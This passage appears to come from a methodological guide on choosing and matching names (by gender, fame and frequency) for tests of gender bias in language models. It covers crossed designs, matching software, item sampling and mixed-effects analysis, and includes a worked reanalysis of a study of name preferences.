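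The gender result may be less discouraging than it looks for anyone choosing words for a gender test this way, because Trott used only words with several meanings, such as "bow" with "ribbon" or "ship" beside it. If most of these seem neither feminine nor masculine to people, there is little variation to predict and the correlation will be low.

Later studies got better results and were much larger. Brysbaert, Martinez and Reviriego Vasallo (2024), in *Moving beyond word frequency based on tally counting*, used a language model to estimate the familiarity of words and phrases. According to *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print*, they obtained GPT-4o estimates for more than 400,000 items, which correlated with human ratings (0.66 to 0.87, depending on the dataset and method) about as strongly as human datasets correlated with each other. In their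 guide, Conde and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 for familiarity, which rose to 0.9 after they trained the models further on some of the human ratings. For German, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2026) published familiarity estimates for 928,000 word forms and new human ratings for 11,000 words.

The guide recommends putting each word in a separate prompt, because earlier answers in the same conversation can influence later ones. If the model's probabilities are available, an average of the ratings weighted by probability is more informative than the top answer. For example, probabilities of 0.1 for a rating of 3, 0.5 for 4 and 0.4 for 5 give an average of 4.3. The scale's direction also needs checking. In *Machine individuality* (2026), the prompt for arousal used 1 for excited and 9 for calm, so the researchers subtracted the models' ratings from 10 to compare them with the published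 human norms.

Models can also judge whole sentences, which could help with templates. *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* (2024) found them useful for coarse plausibility judgments, though people may find some of the sentences that models accept implausible.

A high correlation with published human ratings may just mean that the model saw those ratings in training. Conde and colleagues therefore advise checking it against ratings that people have only just provided. (This requires some care too, because paid raters may themselves get their answers from a chatbot.)

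A high correlation can also hide a bias against one group. Suppose human fame ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, men and women are equally famous on average, and a model matches the ratings exactly except that it rates every woman one point too low. Its correlation with the human ratings is still 0.95. To detect this bias, the tester has to compare the average error for men with the average error for women.

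### The problem of circularity

The same bias would be especially damaging if the tester used the model's ratings to choose names for a test of that model. In the award test, for example, the tester might choose men and women whom the model rates at 5 for fame, when human raters put the men at 5 and the women at 6. If the model's choices follow its own fame ratings, it will pick men and women equally often, because the selection of names has already offset its tendency to underrate women. The tester will then report no bias. If the tester had matched the names on human ratings, the model would have favoured the men.

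Matching on the model's ratings addresses a narrower question, whether gender matters apart from how famous the model rates each person. That can be worth knowing, as long as the tester does not present it as a test of whether the model treats equally famous men and women alike. Using a different model for the ratings helps only partly, because models are trained on much of the same text and may share a bias.

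In *Consistency Without Alignment*, Huynh (2026) had seven language models hint at a hidden pair of objects by choosing from a fixed menu, such as a list of sizes. To avoid circularity, Huynh defined what the experiment varied using only measures derived from human judgments. This rule allows even a vector of 66 numbers fitted by a program, provided the program fitted it to people's judgments rather than to text. The rule does not cover control variables, which included word frequency in subtitles. This exemption is sensible because a word count does not depend on any model's judgment.

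Huynh's results also show why consistent ratings from a model don't establish that it is rating the intended property. Across all seven models and three ways of scoring their answers, the choices depended reliably on the objects shown. But in 8 of the 21 combinations of model and scoring method, the model's score on the task's intended measure was indistinguishable from that of random choice. Similarly, a model could give stable fame ratings that mostly reflect something else, such as how common a name is.

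Human ratings can be inconsistent, and raters can share the bias that a test is looking for. Huynh excluded ratings of how pleasant, precious or arousing objects are, partly because ratings of the same object varied more between people than average ratings varied between objects. Participants in the false-fame experiments were quicker to call a half-familiar man famous than a half-familiar woman, so a simple fame rating might overstate the fame of men. Asking raters what each person is known for would reduce this problem.

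Conde and colleagues recommend using model-generated norms only to supplement human ratings of the same items. A tester with thousands of candidates could still use a model to narrow them down and then have people rate those that remain. The model's cutoff should be lenient, because the women it underrates would otherwise never reach the human raters.

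## How is a set built that separates gender, fame and frequency?

Once the tester has measured the candidate names, the next job is to choose a set in which gender, fame and frequency vary independently. The usual solution is a *crossed design*, which contains every combination of these properties in equal numbers. Suppose that in the award test a name scores 0.1 more if it belongs to a man and 0.8 more if it belongs to someone famous. On the original list, 80% of the men are famous but only 40% of the women:

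| | Famous men | Unknown men | Famous women | Unknown women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Share of that gender, original list | 80% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of that gender, crossed set | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The men on the original list average 0.74 and the women 0.32, a raw gap of 0.42. In the crossed set, the men average 0.50 and the women 0.40, so the true effect of gender is 0.10. Fame accounts for the other 0.32 of the raw gap.

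A crossed set can also show whether the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, the model might favour men by 0.20 among unknown people and not at all among famous ones. The average gap would be 0.10, but a company that screens unknown applicants would care about the 0.20 gap.

### Filling the eight cells

For the award test, a tester might use two levels each of gender, fame and name frequency, which gives eight combinations, or cells, from famous men with common names to unknown women with rare names. The numbers in this example are invented.

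The tester first writes down what each explanation predicts. If gender drives the model's choices, the four male cells will score higher on average than the four female cells. If fame does, the four famous cells will score higher than the four unknown ones. If frequency does, the cells with common names will score higher than those with rare names. Each comparison uses every name in the set, and the other two properties cancel out because both sides contain the same mix of them.

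The tester takes 1,500 candidate names from an encyclopedia, all of people born between 1920 and 1960, and makes another 1,500 to represent unknown people by combining first names and surnames from the same decades. The limit on birth years excludes people like Isaac Newton, whose name suggests a different century from the made-up names.

Many candidates are unsuitable. The tester removes names shared by two well-known people, such as Steve McQueen, and people known mainly for crimes, because their reputation would affect an award test. The tester also removes famous people the model can't identify and names whose gender the model gets wrong. The tester checks the made-up names too, because a common name often belongs to somebody notable. Peter Walker, one of the nonfamous names in Banaji and Greenwald's experiments, was also the name of a British cabinet minister.

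This leaves 1,800 names. The tester calls the most frequent third common and the least frequent third rare, and drops the third in between. But a full name has more than one frequency. The tester can count the full name, or count the first name and surname separately and average their Zipf values. The choice makes a large difference to the number of candidates in each cell:

| | Full name common | Full name rare | Parts common | Parts rare |
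|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous men | 380 | 8 | 180 | 150 |
| Famous women | 165 | 5 | 70 | 60 |
| Unknown men | 30 | 290 | 175 | 195 |
| Unknown women | 25 | 297 | 175 | 195 |

People write the full names of famous people so often that only five famous women have rare full names. A crossed set based on full names could therefore have at most five names per cell, and fewer after matching on anything else.

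This problem arises whenever two properties are strongly correlated. If both follow bell curves with a correlation of $\rho$ and the tester splits each at its median, the share of candidates that are high on the first and low on the second is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}.$$

The share is 25% with no correlation, 10% with a correlation of 0.8 and 5% with a correlation of 0.95. A large pool may still contain enough of these candidates, but most of them will lie close to the cutoffs, so the "high" and "low" groups will hardly differ.

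The tester in the example decides to cross the frequency of the name's parts. Famous people can have a common first name and surname, like James Taylor and Judy Collins, or rare ones, like Sylvester Stallone and Meryl Streep. Every cell now has at least 60 candidates. The set can separate gender, fame and the frequency of the parts from one another, but not fame from the frequency of the full name.

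### Matching names across the cells

Sorting names into "famous" and "unknown" does not make the famous men and famous women equally famous. If fame runs from 0 to 1, the famous men might average 0.9 and the famous women 0.7. With an effect of 0.8 per unit of fame, this difference would add 0.16 to the gap between men and women among famous people and 0.08 to the gap in the whole set. If the true gender effect were 0.10, the tester would report 0.18. The false-fame experiments had the same weakness, and their gender bias reversed when the women on the list were better known.

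The tester therefore matches individual names across the cells. One method is to set a tolerance for each property, such as ten percentage points of recognition. Another is to calculate a single distance between two names and choose the closest. The distance has to use standardised values, or the property with the largest numbers will dominate:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{a_j - b_j}{s_j}\right)^2}$$

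Here $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the two names' values on property $j$, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of that property among the candidates. Suppose the tester needs a match for a famous man and has two women to choose from:

| | Frequency of parts (Zipf) | Share of people who recognise the name | Year of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous man | 4.6 | 70% | 1940 |
| First woman | 4.5 | 64% | 1950 |
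| Second woman | 3.8 | 70% | 1942 |
| Standard deviation | 0.4 | 20 points | 10 years |

After standardising, the distances are 1.07 for the first woman and 2.01 for the second, so the first woman is the better match. Without standardising, the distances are 11.7 and 2.2, because a gap of ten years outweighs every other difference. That would favour the second woman, even though the parts of her name are about six times rarer than the man's, which is a serious mismatch in a test of frequency.

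This formula gives every property equal weight. If the tester includes three measures of fame and one of frequency, fame will count three times as much as frequency. Nayeem and Rafiei's matching rule used unequal weights. Choosing such weights means judging which mismatches would do the most damage, and the tester should publish the weights.

### Programs that choose the items

Psychologists long did this matching by hand, which is slow and hard for anyone else to reproduce. Taylor, Beith and Sereno (2020), in *LexOPS*, describe a free program that builds crossed sets from any table of measured items. The user specifies the properties to cross, the properties to control with a tolerance for each, and the number of items per cell. LexOPS then works as follows:

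1. It picks one cell, rotating among the cells so that each takes this role equally often.
2. It draws a random item from that cell.
3. In every other cell, it finds the unused items that lie within the tolerances of the drawn item, and picks one of them at random.
4. If any cell has no such item, it discards the attempt and draws again.
5. It repeats this until it has enough matched sets or runs out of candidates.

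In the award test, each successful round gives eight names, one per cell, so 20 rounds give 160 names. A tolerance of 0.2 on the Zipf scale allows a matched name to be up to 1.6 times as common or as rare as the drawn one, so two matched names can differ in frequency by a factor of up to 2.5. LexOPS can also compare every item with all the others in its set, which keeps every pair within the tolerance but makes matches harder to find.

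Taylor and colleagues tested LexOPS on the designs of four published experiments with carefully matched words. In every case, the program found words that fitted the original conditions and matched at least as closely as the original words on all the control properties.

The program can also suggest replacements for a single word, which helps when the item has to fit a template. For a sentence about a man who had never seen such an enormous butterfly, it suggested replacing "butterfly" with "satellite", "orchestra", "champagne" or "machinery", listed from the closest match down. All four matched on the chosen properties, but a person still had to spot words that make little sense in the sentence, such as "champagne" after "enormous".

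*SOS! An algorithm and software for the stochastic optimization of stimuli* (Armstrong, Watson and Plaut, 2012) describes a program that starts with a random selection of items and improves it by swapping them. Boland, Bunder and Heathcote explain in *Picking Items for Experimental Sets* (2013) that SOS uses two kinds of rule. A hard constraint must be met, for example that at least half of people recognise each famous woman. A soft constraint adds a penalty that grows as the lists diverge, and SOS swaps items to reduce the total penalty.

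Suppose the 20 famous men have an average recognition rate of 70% and the 20 famous women 64%. If the penalty is the squared difference, it is 36. Replacing a woman whom 50% of people recognise with one whom 90% recognise raises the women's average to 66% and cuts the penalty to 16. SOS also accepts some swaps that increase the penalty, though fewer as the search goes on. Otherwise it could end with a mediocre selection that no single swap can improve.

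Lists with the same average can still be very different. If 95% of people recognise five of the men and 35% recognise the other five, while 65% recognise each of ten women, both lists average 65%. But a model that favours only very famous people would favour half the men and none of the women. SOS can match standard deviations as well as averages, which would prevent this mismatch, but Boland and colleagues argue that such summaries are not enough. They match the whole distribution by comparing how many items in each list fall at or below each value.

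For example, three lists of five names might contain only one-syllable, only two-syllable and only three-syllable names, respectively. Comparing simple counts makes the first list equally different from the other two. With running totals, the lists become (5, 5, 5), (0, 5, 5) and (0, 0, 5), so the first differs by 5 from the second and by 10 from the third. Matching running totals takes longer. Within two hours, the best version of this method found a provably optimal set in 37% of the test problems, compared with 73% for the best version that used simple counts.

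An easier method, from the teaching slides *designing stimuli*, is to draw many random sets, measure how much the distributions overlap in each, and keep the best. This may well be good enough for a few dozen names.

### Checking the balance and freezing the set

Many researchers check a finished set with a significance test and call the lists matched if the famous men and women do not differ significantly in fame. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, call this practice "conceptually misguided and pragmatically useless".

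Suppose 10 famous men average 0.70 on the fame scale and 10 famous women average 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. The test gives a p-value of 0.11, so the difference in fame is not significant. But if the effect of fame is 0.8 per unit, that difference still adds 0.12 to the gap between famous men and famous women, more than gender itself adds. With 40 names of each gender and the same averages, the p-value would fall to about 0.001, but the bias in the result would be the same.

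A significance test is also the wrong way to check the match, because it tests for a difference between the populations that the names came from. The tester already knows that famous men are better known on average than famous women, and needs to know how much the chosen names differ, which can be calculated directly. To check the match, the tester can list the difference on each property, plot the distributions, and multiply each difference by the largest effect that the property could plausibly have. If the product is small compared with the gender effect the tester wants to detect, the match is close enough.

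The last step is to freeze the set by saving the names, their measurements, the prompts and the code before the model answers any award questions. Each pair should appear in both orders, since the order of the names had the largest influence in Bhetwal and colleagues' study. LexOPS lets the user save a random seed, a number that makes the program produce the same list again. Another researcher can reuse the seed to repeat the test with the same names, or change it to get new names that meet the same specification.

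During selection, the tester may ask the model who a person is or which gender a name suggests, but not who deserves the award. If the tester drops names because the model gives surprising answers to that question, the set will tend to confirm whatever the tester expected.

### Removing the person from a famous name

A tester can remove a name's famous bearer but keep its parts by swapping surnames among famous people of the same gender. Isaac Newton and Charles Darwin become Isaac Darwin and Charles Newton, and Marie Curie and Jane Austen become Marie Austen and Jane Curie. Each first name and surname occurs as often on the new list as on the old one. The swap preserves gender, the frequency of the parts and, usually, their tokenization.

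If exchanging parts of the names lowers the preference for men from 0.42 to 0.10, those parts cannot have produced the other 0.32. The tester has to check that the new names don't also belong to well-known people. Charles Newton, for example, was a well-known Victorian archaeologist.

The exchange does not separate fame from the frequency of the full name, because "Isaac Darwin" is both rare and unknown. A model may favour "Isaac Newton" because of the information about Newton in its training text or because the full name appears there so often.

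Unknown people with very common full names can help separate frequency from fame. If John Smith does no better than an unknown man with a rare name, frequency alone is probably not enough to win the award. But mentions of John Smith refer to thousands of different men, while nearly all mentions of Newton refer to one, so the two kinds of frequency may have different effects.

Stage names offer another way to separate fame from frequency, because the same person has a common name and a rare one. Elton John was born Reginald Dwight, and Tina Turner was born Anna Mae Bullock. If the model rates Reginald Dwight as highly as Elton John, the rating depends more on what the model has learned about the person than on how frequent the name is. A low rating would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have connected the name with Elton John. There are also few such people, and most are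 entertainers or writers.

People refer to men and women differently, which complicates frequency counts. Atir and Ferguson (2018), in *How gender determines the way we speak about professionals*, found that people are more than twice as likely to use the surname alone for a male professional as for a female one. Participants also judged researchers more famous and eminent when a text called them by surname alone, and considered scientists referred to this way 14% more deserving of a career award. A test about awards that mentions "Darwin" and "Marie Curie" would therefore give the man an advantage unrelated to his gender or actual fame.

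Full-name counts can also mislead, because people use full names more often for female politicians than for male ones. *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit* reports that commenters used the full name in 17% of references to male politicians and 41% of references to female ones. They used the surname alone in 70% and 22%, respectively. If a male and a female politician have equal full-name counts, these averages imply that people mention the man about 2.4 times as often overall. A tester who matches on full-name counts may therefore choose men who are considerably better known than the women. Counting all references to each person would avoid this, but it requires working out which "Smith" each mention refers to, so matching directly on recognition is easier.

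### Pairs, minimal pairs and invented people

A full crossed design is not always necessary or possible, and the alternatives give up different things:

| Design | Example | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | A famous man and an equally famous woman | Handles many measured properties at once | Cannot measure the effect of fame |
| Crossed design | All eight cells | Measures each effect and how they combine | Some cells may be nearly empty |
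| Minimal pairs | Peter Walker and Susan Walker | Keeps most of the item identical | The part that changes has several properties |
| Invented people | An unknown name with a biography | The tester controls what the model reads about the person | May miss what the model learned about real people |

Matched pairs are enough if the tester only wants to know whether gender matters among people of similar fame. They use candidates efficiently because the tester doesn't have to find famous people with rare names. But if every pair consists of famous people, the result may not hold for unknown people.

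In a minimal pair, the tester changes as little as possible. Daniel Reed and Danielle Reed share a surname and most of a first name, but the first names may still differ in frequency, tokens and the typical age of people who have them. The tester can make an even smaller change by keeping a name that both men and women have, such as Taylor Reed, and varying only the pronoun in the sentence. The name's frequency then stays the same, but the test measures the model's response to "he" and "she", which also differ in frequency. A pronoun may also affect the model less than a strongly gendered name would.

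Inventing people fills the cells that no real person fits. The tester writes biographies of equal merit, some describing a household name and others someone unknown outside their town, and randomly assigns them to male and female names. Over many prompts, every name appears with every biography, which makes fame independent of gender and frequency and averages out the peculiarities of individual names and biographies.

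An invented person's biography can state that they are famous, whereas a model has learned of Marie Curie's fame from thousands of texts. A model could ignore the stated fame and still favour Curie. Invented people are therefore the better choice for testing a claim about job applicants, whom the model has probably never read about, while a claim about how models judge historical figures needs real ones.

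### Conditions with the confound but not the concept

A tester can also check a rival explanation by using pairs that differ in the confound but not in the target concept. In the award test, the tester could pair unknown men who have common names with unknown men who have rare ones, so that gender cannot affect the choice. If the model picks the common name in 70 of 100 pairs, frequency alone can produce a strong preference, and the 85 choices in favour of men in the original test are much weaker evidence of a gender preference.

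The comparison is fair only if the confound is equally strong in both tests. If the men's names in the original test were ten times as frequent as the women's, the common names in the control should also be ten times as frequent as the rare ones. A smaller difference in the control would understate how much frequency could have affected the original result.

An earlier study of dialect shows how such conditions can help. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 on texts in African American English and standard American English that did not mention the writer's race. In one version of the test, each pair of texts had the same meaning, so a difference in content could not explain the results. The models associated the African American English texts with more negative traits. They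 also had to sentence imaginary murderers to life in prison or death based on a text each had written. They chose death for 27.7% of those who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard American English.

One rival explanation was that the models responded negatively to any nonstandard text. Hofmann and colleagues therefore also tested nonstandard texts that did not suggest a Black writer: other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and standard texts with errors added. These tests showed that a general bias against dialects or errors could not adequately explain the original results. The models are old now, but the design is still good. Without these conditions, the study would have shown a preference for standard English and left its link to race uncertain.

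In other experiments, the control removes the association and keeps everything else the same. Wang adapted the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word and are slower when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in green. One prompt redefined "doctor" as "forest", and its control gave the same definition to a word with weak associations, such as "class". Both prompts had the same correct answer, "forest", and the same competing answer, "hospital", which is associated with "doctor". Any general preference for one of these answers therefore affected both prompts and cancelled out.

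In one small model, the correct answer led by 8.03 on a logarithmic scale when the defined word was "doctor" and by 16.78 when it was "class". Because a single control word may have its own peculiarities, Wang averaged the results of six for each item, drawn from a pool of six to eight. The average lead was 16.64, which puts the interference from "doctor" at 8.61. The control words had to be weak in the context of each item. "Thing" and "object" worked for some items, but others needed words such as "class" or "record" because generic placeholders were plausible answers there.

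In Wang's analysis across all the models, interference still rose by 0.65 for each point of frequency difference on the Zipf scale, compared with an average interference of between 1.31 and 2.71 in each model. Keeping the answers fixed therefore doesn't remove the need to measure frequency.

The award test can use the same idea. The tester keeps the rival candidate's name fixed and changes only the other name, using a man's name, a woman's name and a neutral label such as "the second candidate" in turn. Any quirks of the rival's name then affect all three conditions alike. Comparing the results with those for the neutral label can also show whether the model favours men, disfavours women or does both, although the label may be at a disadvantage for other reasons.

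### Objections to matching

Matching tends to select unusual items. If famous men are generally better known than famous women, lists matched for fame will contain lesser-known famous men and unusually well-known famous women. Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019) show in *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* how much the choice of items can affect a result. They had 94 people identify spoken words against a background of voices, which gave accuracy scores for 1,081 words. They then searched for balanced lists of 50 words that would give the most extreme results.

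For each of three properties of words, including frequency, researchers found one pair of lists that showed a strong positive effect and another that showed a strong negative one. When they controlled for other properties, the lists matched almost perfectly on them. Someone can therefore build a set that passes every check for balance and still produces the result they want.

Finding lists that gave misleading results required looking at the accuracy scores first. When a program chose 5,000 pairs of balanced lists without seeing the scores, misleading results were rare. One property, how similar a word's sound-alikes are to one another, had no effect in the full set of words, though earlier studies with matched lists had reported one. It produced a significant result in only 2.1% of the pairs, 41 in one direction and 64 in the other.

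Missing a real effect was much more common. Frequency clearly affects how well people recognise words, but 27% of the pairs showed no effect. Liben-Nowell and colleagues recommend using larger and more representative sets of items, and adjusting for the other properties with regression. *Statistics in Psycholinguistics* also criticises researchers' reliance on factorial designs.

Matching still has an advantage over regression when the men and women barely overlap in fame, because a regression would have to extrapolate to levels of fame where there is no data. A tester of language models can also generate hundreds of matched sets with different seeds and run them all, which is hard to do with human participants. If the gender gap is similar across the sets, it does not depend on which names happened to be selected. Similar results do not make the names typical, so the claim should cover only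 the range of fame in which men and women overlap.

Imprecise measurements cause a less obvious problem. Suppose famous men average 5 on a fame scale and famous women 3, and the tester selects people of both genders with a rating of 4. Some of the men got a 4 because their ratings came out too low by chance, and some of the women because theirs came out too high. If the ratings have a reliability of $r$ within each gender, the expected difference in true fame between the selected men and women is

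$$(1-r)(\bar F_{men} - \bar F_{women}).$$

If the ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and the men in the full pool are rated 2 points more famous than the women on average, then men and women with identical ratings still differ in actual fame by an average of (1 − 0.8) × 2 = 0.4 points, with the men more famous. More raters would reduce this difference. The tester can also check the match with a second measure of fame that was not used in the selection.

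The people who choose items may also bias the result unintentionally. *The potential for experimenter bias effects in word recognition experiments* (Forster, 2000) showed that researchers can often predict which of two equally frequent words people will recognise faster. A researcher with this knowledge who expects a certain result may lean towards words that produce it, even while following all the matching rules. Someone who uses language models every day could easily have similar intuitions about which names the models favour. Having a program select items at random removes this influence from the final choice, but not from the pool of candidates or the rules for discarding them. The tester should therefore settle both in writing beforehand.

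The list of properties to control has no natural end. In the subtitle of *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance*, Cutler (1981) asked whether psychologists would be able to run any experiments on language at all in 1990. Lewis and Vladeanu (2006) observe that the research continued mainly because researchers picked a limited number of variables and ignored the rest. Crossing every property is impractical, since ten properties with two levels each would need 1,024 cells.

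An overlooked property can explain only a small part of the gap unless it differs a lot between the men and the women or has a large effect on the score. For example, a property that adds 0.2 to a name's score would have to be 50 percentage points more common among the men than among the women to produce a gap of 0.10 by itself. A critic who suspects such a property can measure it on the published names and calculate how much of the gap it could explain.

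## How many items are needed, and how are the results analysed?

A balanced set of names is one of many the tester could have drawn. With a different random seed, LexOPS would have picked other famous men and other unknown women, and the gap between the genders would have been slightly different. The tester wants a conclusion that also holds for names outside the set, so the names are a sample, like the voters in an opinion poll. The templates around the names are also a sample.

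Psychologists treated participants as a sample long before they did the same with words. Suppose researchers test whether people read nouns faster than verbs, using 20 of each. They average each participant's reading times for nouns and for verbs, then check whether the difference is large compared with how much it varies between participants. A significant result means that new participants would probably also read *these* nouns faster than these verbs. But a few unusually easy nouns would speed up everybody, so the result could disappear with other nouns. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called generalising to other words from such a test the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the test treats the words used as if they were every word of interest. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases,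 the usual tests could report nonexistent effects at least ten times as often as they should.

*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) extends the argument to tests that use pictures of particular Black and white people. A researcher who ignores the differences between the pictures can mistake a peculiarity of those faces for an effect of race. Adding participants does not help, yet researchers tend to add them anyway. A later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017), reports that studies in one field averaged 80 participants and only 12 people for them to judge.

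Tests of language models can be far more lopsided, because it costs little to give a model the same 16 names thousands of times.

### The number of names and the number of responses

Suppose a tester collects 8,000 scores for men's names and 8,000 for women's names. Average scores differ between names of the same gender, with a standard deviation $\sigma_N$ of 0.5. Scores for a single name also vary, with a standard deviation $\sigma_R$ of 1.

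With $m$ responses to a name, their average has a variance of $\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_R^2/m$. More responses shrink only the second part, because the name keeps its peculiarity however often the model sees it. Averaging over $n$ names divides the whole variance by $n$. Subtracting one group's average from the other's adds the two variances together, so the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(\sigma_N^2 + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{m}\right)}.$$

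A tester who treats all 8,000 responses in each group as independent will instead calculate $\sqrt{2 \times 1.25/8000}$, or about 0.018, whatever the number of names. The last column shows how often that tester would report a significant gender gap if none existed:

| Names per group | Responses per name | Correct standard error | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 89% |
| 80 | 100 | 0.08 | 67% |
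| 800 | 10 | 0.03 | 24% |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.018 | 5% |

With 8 names per group, even a million responses per name would leave the standard error at 0.25. Judd and colleagues' review describes the same limit in experiments with people. If the number of faces stays fixed, the chance of detecting a real effect levels off as researchers add participants, often well below 100%.

The formula also tells the tester how many names to collect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $\Delta$, the standard error has to be about $\Delta/2.8$, which requires roughly

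$$n = \frac{15.7\,(\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_R^2/m)}{\Delta^2}$$

names per group. With 100 responses per name, that is about 16 names for a gap of 0.5, 100 for a gap of 0.2 and 410 for a gap of 0.1. The crossed set from the award test had 160 names, 80 of each gender, and its true gender effect was 0.10. With these standard deviations, it would detect that effect only about one time in four. No single number of names is therefore enough for every test, and the tester has to estimate $\sigma_N$ from a pilot with a few dozen names that will not appear in the final set.

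Matching can reduce the number of items needed. Slides by Schuurman (2011) summarise a reply to Clark by Raaijmakers and co-workers, who pointed out that researchers rarely pick words at random. If they match the words carefully across conditions, the conditions differ less by chance and the traditional test is much less biased. In the example, if matching makes the peculiarities of paired names correlate at 0.5, the standard error for eight pairs falls from 0.25 to 0.18, but the traditional test would still give 0.018. Matching also doesn't show that the result holds for other pairs.

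Some claims are only about the items tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. If a company only wants to know how its screening tool ranks last year's 300 applicants, their names are the whole population, and the variation between names adds no uncertainty. If it wants to predict how the tool will treat next year's applicants, it needs the larger standard error.

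### Mixed-effects models

The simplest correct analysis is to average the responses to each name and compare the averages, so that 16 names give 16 numbers and not 16,000. This works well if every name has the same number of responses and appears in the same templates. For anything more complicated, researchers use a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that allows for several sources of variation at once:

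$$y_{ntr} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G_n + u_n + v_t + w_t G_n + e_{ntr}$$

Here $y_{ntr}$ is the score of name $n$ in template $t$ on response $r$, and $G_n$ is 1 for men's names and 0 for women's. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the average gender gap. It is a *fixed effect*, a quantity the tester wants to know for its own sake. The other terms are *random effects*, which allow for names that score unusually high ($u_n$), templates that produce high scores for all names ($v_t$), and templates in which the gender gap is unusually large or small ($w_t$). The tester mainly needs to know how much these vary, because that determines how much the results might change with other names and templates.

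Leaving out $w_t$ treats the gender gap as identical in every template. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) found in simulations that omitting terms of this kind can produce a very large number of false positives. If the gap varies between templates with a standard deviation of $\sigma_W$, using $k$ templates adds $\sigma_W^2/k$ to the squared standard error. With 80 names per group and a $\sigma_W$ of 0.3, the standard error is 0.31 with one template, 0.16 with five and 0.10 with twenty. A tester who used only one template would therefore lose most of the precision gained from 160 names.

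*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied a formula like this to language models' ratings of safety and political ideology. Standard errors that ignored the choice of prompt and rating model were 53% to 70% too small. In simulations, adding items narrowed the confidence intervals but did not reduce the error from using one prompt and one rating model, so the intervals contained the true value less often.

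The same reasoning applies to the models under test. Someone who tests three models can treat them as fixed and draw conclusions about those three, or treat them as a very small sample of language models in general. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends comparing two models by giving both the same items and analysing the difference item by item. If "Gladys Knight" scores high in both models, subtracting one score from the other removes that shared advantage.

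### A worked case with 300,000 choices

Bhetwal and colleagues' study of first names shows that such a regression is useful but leaves much open. They gave each model 2,000 pairs of names and used every pair in all 30 of their sentences. In half of the pairs, the names had the same gender but came from different decades, and in the other half they came from the same decade but differed in gender. Gender therefore cannot explain a preference in the first half, nor can the decade explain one in the second. They randomised the order of the names.

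The regression predicted whether the model would choose the second name, using the differences between the two names in gender, age, popularity and race. It also had a term for the sentence and a constant for the general preference for whichever name came first. The coefficients are in log-odds. A coefficient of 0.69 doubles the odds, and one of −0.69 halves them. A positive coefficient means that the model favoured names that were male, older, more popular or more typical of white Americans:

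| Model | Odds for the first name | Male | Older | Popular | White | Female name chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 22.1 to 1 | −0.44 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 52% |
| Qwen | 10.5 to 1 | −0.49 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 54% |
| Gemma | 4.8 to 1 | −0.58 | 0.34 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 58% |
| Mistral | 3.3 to 1 | −0.79 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 64% |
| Llama | 2.5 to 1 | −0.25 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.06 | 55% |

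The last column roughly converts the gender coefficients into choice rates. It treats each difference as the second name's value minus the first's, and omits the regression's other terms. For Mistral, when the man's name is second, the log-odds of choosing it are −1.21 − 0.79 = −2.00, a probability of 12%. When the woman's name is second, the log-odds of choosing it are −1.21 + 0.79 = −0.42, a probability of 40%, so Mistral chooses the man's name the other 60% of the time. Averaged over both orders, it chooses the man's name 36% of the time and the woman's 64%.

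Phi's gender coefficient is nearly twice as large as Llama's, but gender changes Phi's choices less because Phi almost always picks whichever name comes first. Reporting only the coefficients could therefore mislead readers into thinking that gender affects Phi's choices more than Llama's.

The paper mentions no term for individual names or pairs, although each pair produced 30 responses. This probably matters little for the gender result, because there are so many pairs. If pairs differ from one another with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the 1,000 pairs of different gender give a standard error of about 0.03. Having only 30 sentences limits precision more. Bhetwal and colleagues found that the bias depended heavily on the sentence. If the gender coefficient varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.5, the choice of sentences gives a standard error of about 0.09. Most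 of the gender coefficients would still be far from zero, but several of those for race and popularity would not.

The age result has at least two other explanations. First, some sentences mention a 45th birthday, a retirement account or a tax return. A name from the 1980s suits the person's likely age in these sentences, so the average preference for older names depends on how many sentences describe adults. Second, people with names from the 1980s have had decades longer to appear in text than people with names from the 2010s. The study measured popularity by the number of babies given a name, which doesn't capture this difference. It also didn't measure fame, so a name like Hillary counts as an ordinary woman's name.

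Bhetwal and colleagues drew names only from the 500 most popular for each gender and decade, so their results may not hold for rare names. Wolfe and Caliskan found that rare names can behave quite differently in BERT. The paper is also inconsistent about which models were tested. The abstract mentions six, but the paper lists five. The description of the experiment names Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, while the results are for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The preference for female names appears in all five rows of results, so it doesn't depend on which versions produced two of them, but comparisons between small and large models would depend on the versions used.

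### Matching compared with regression

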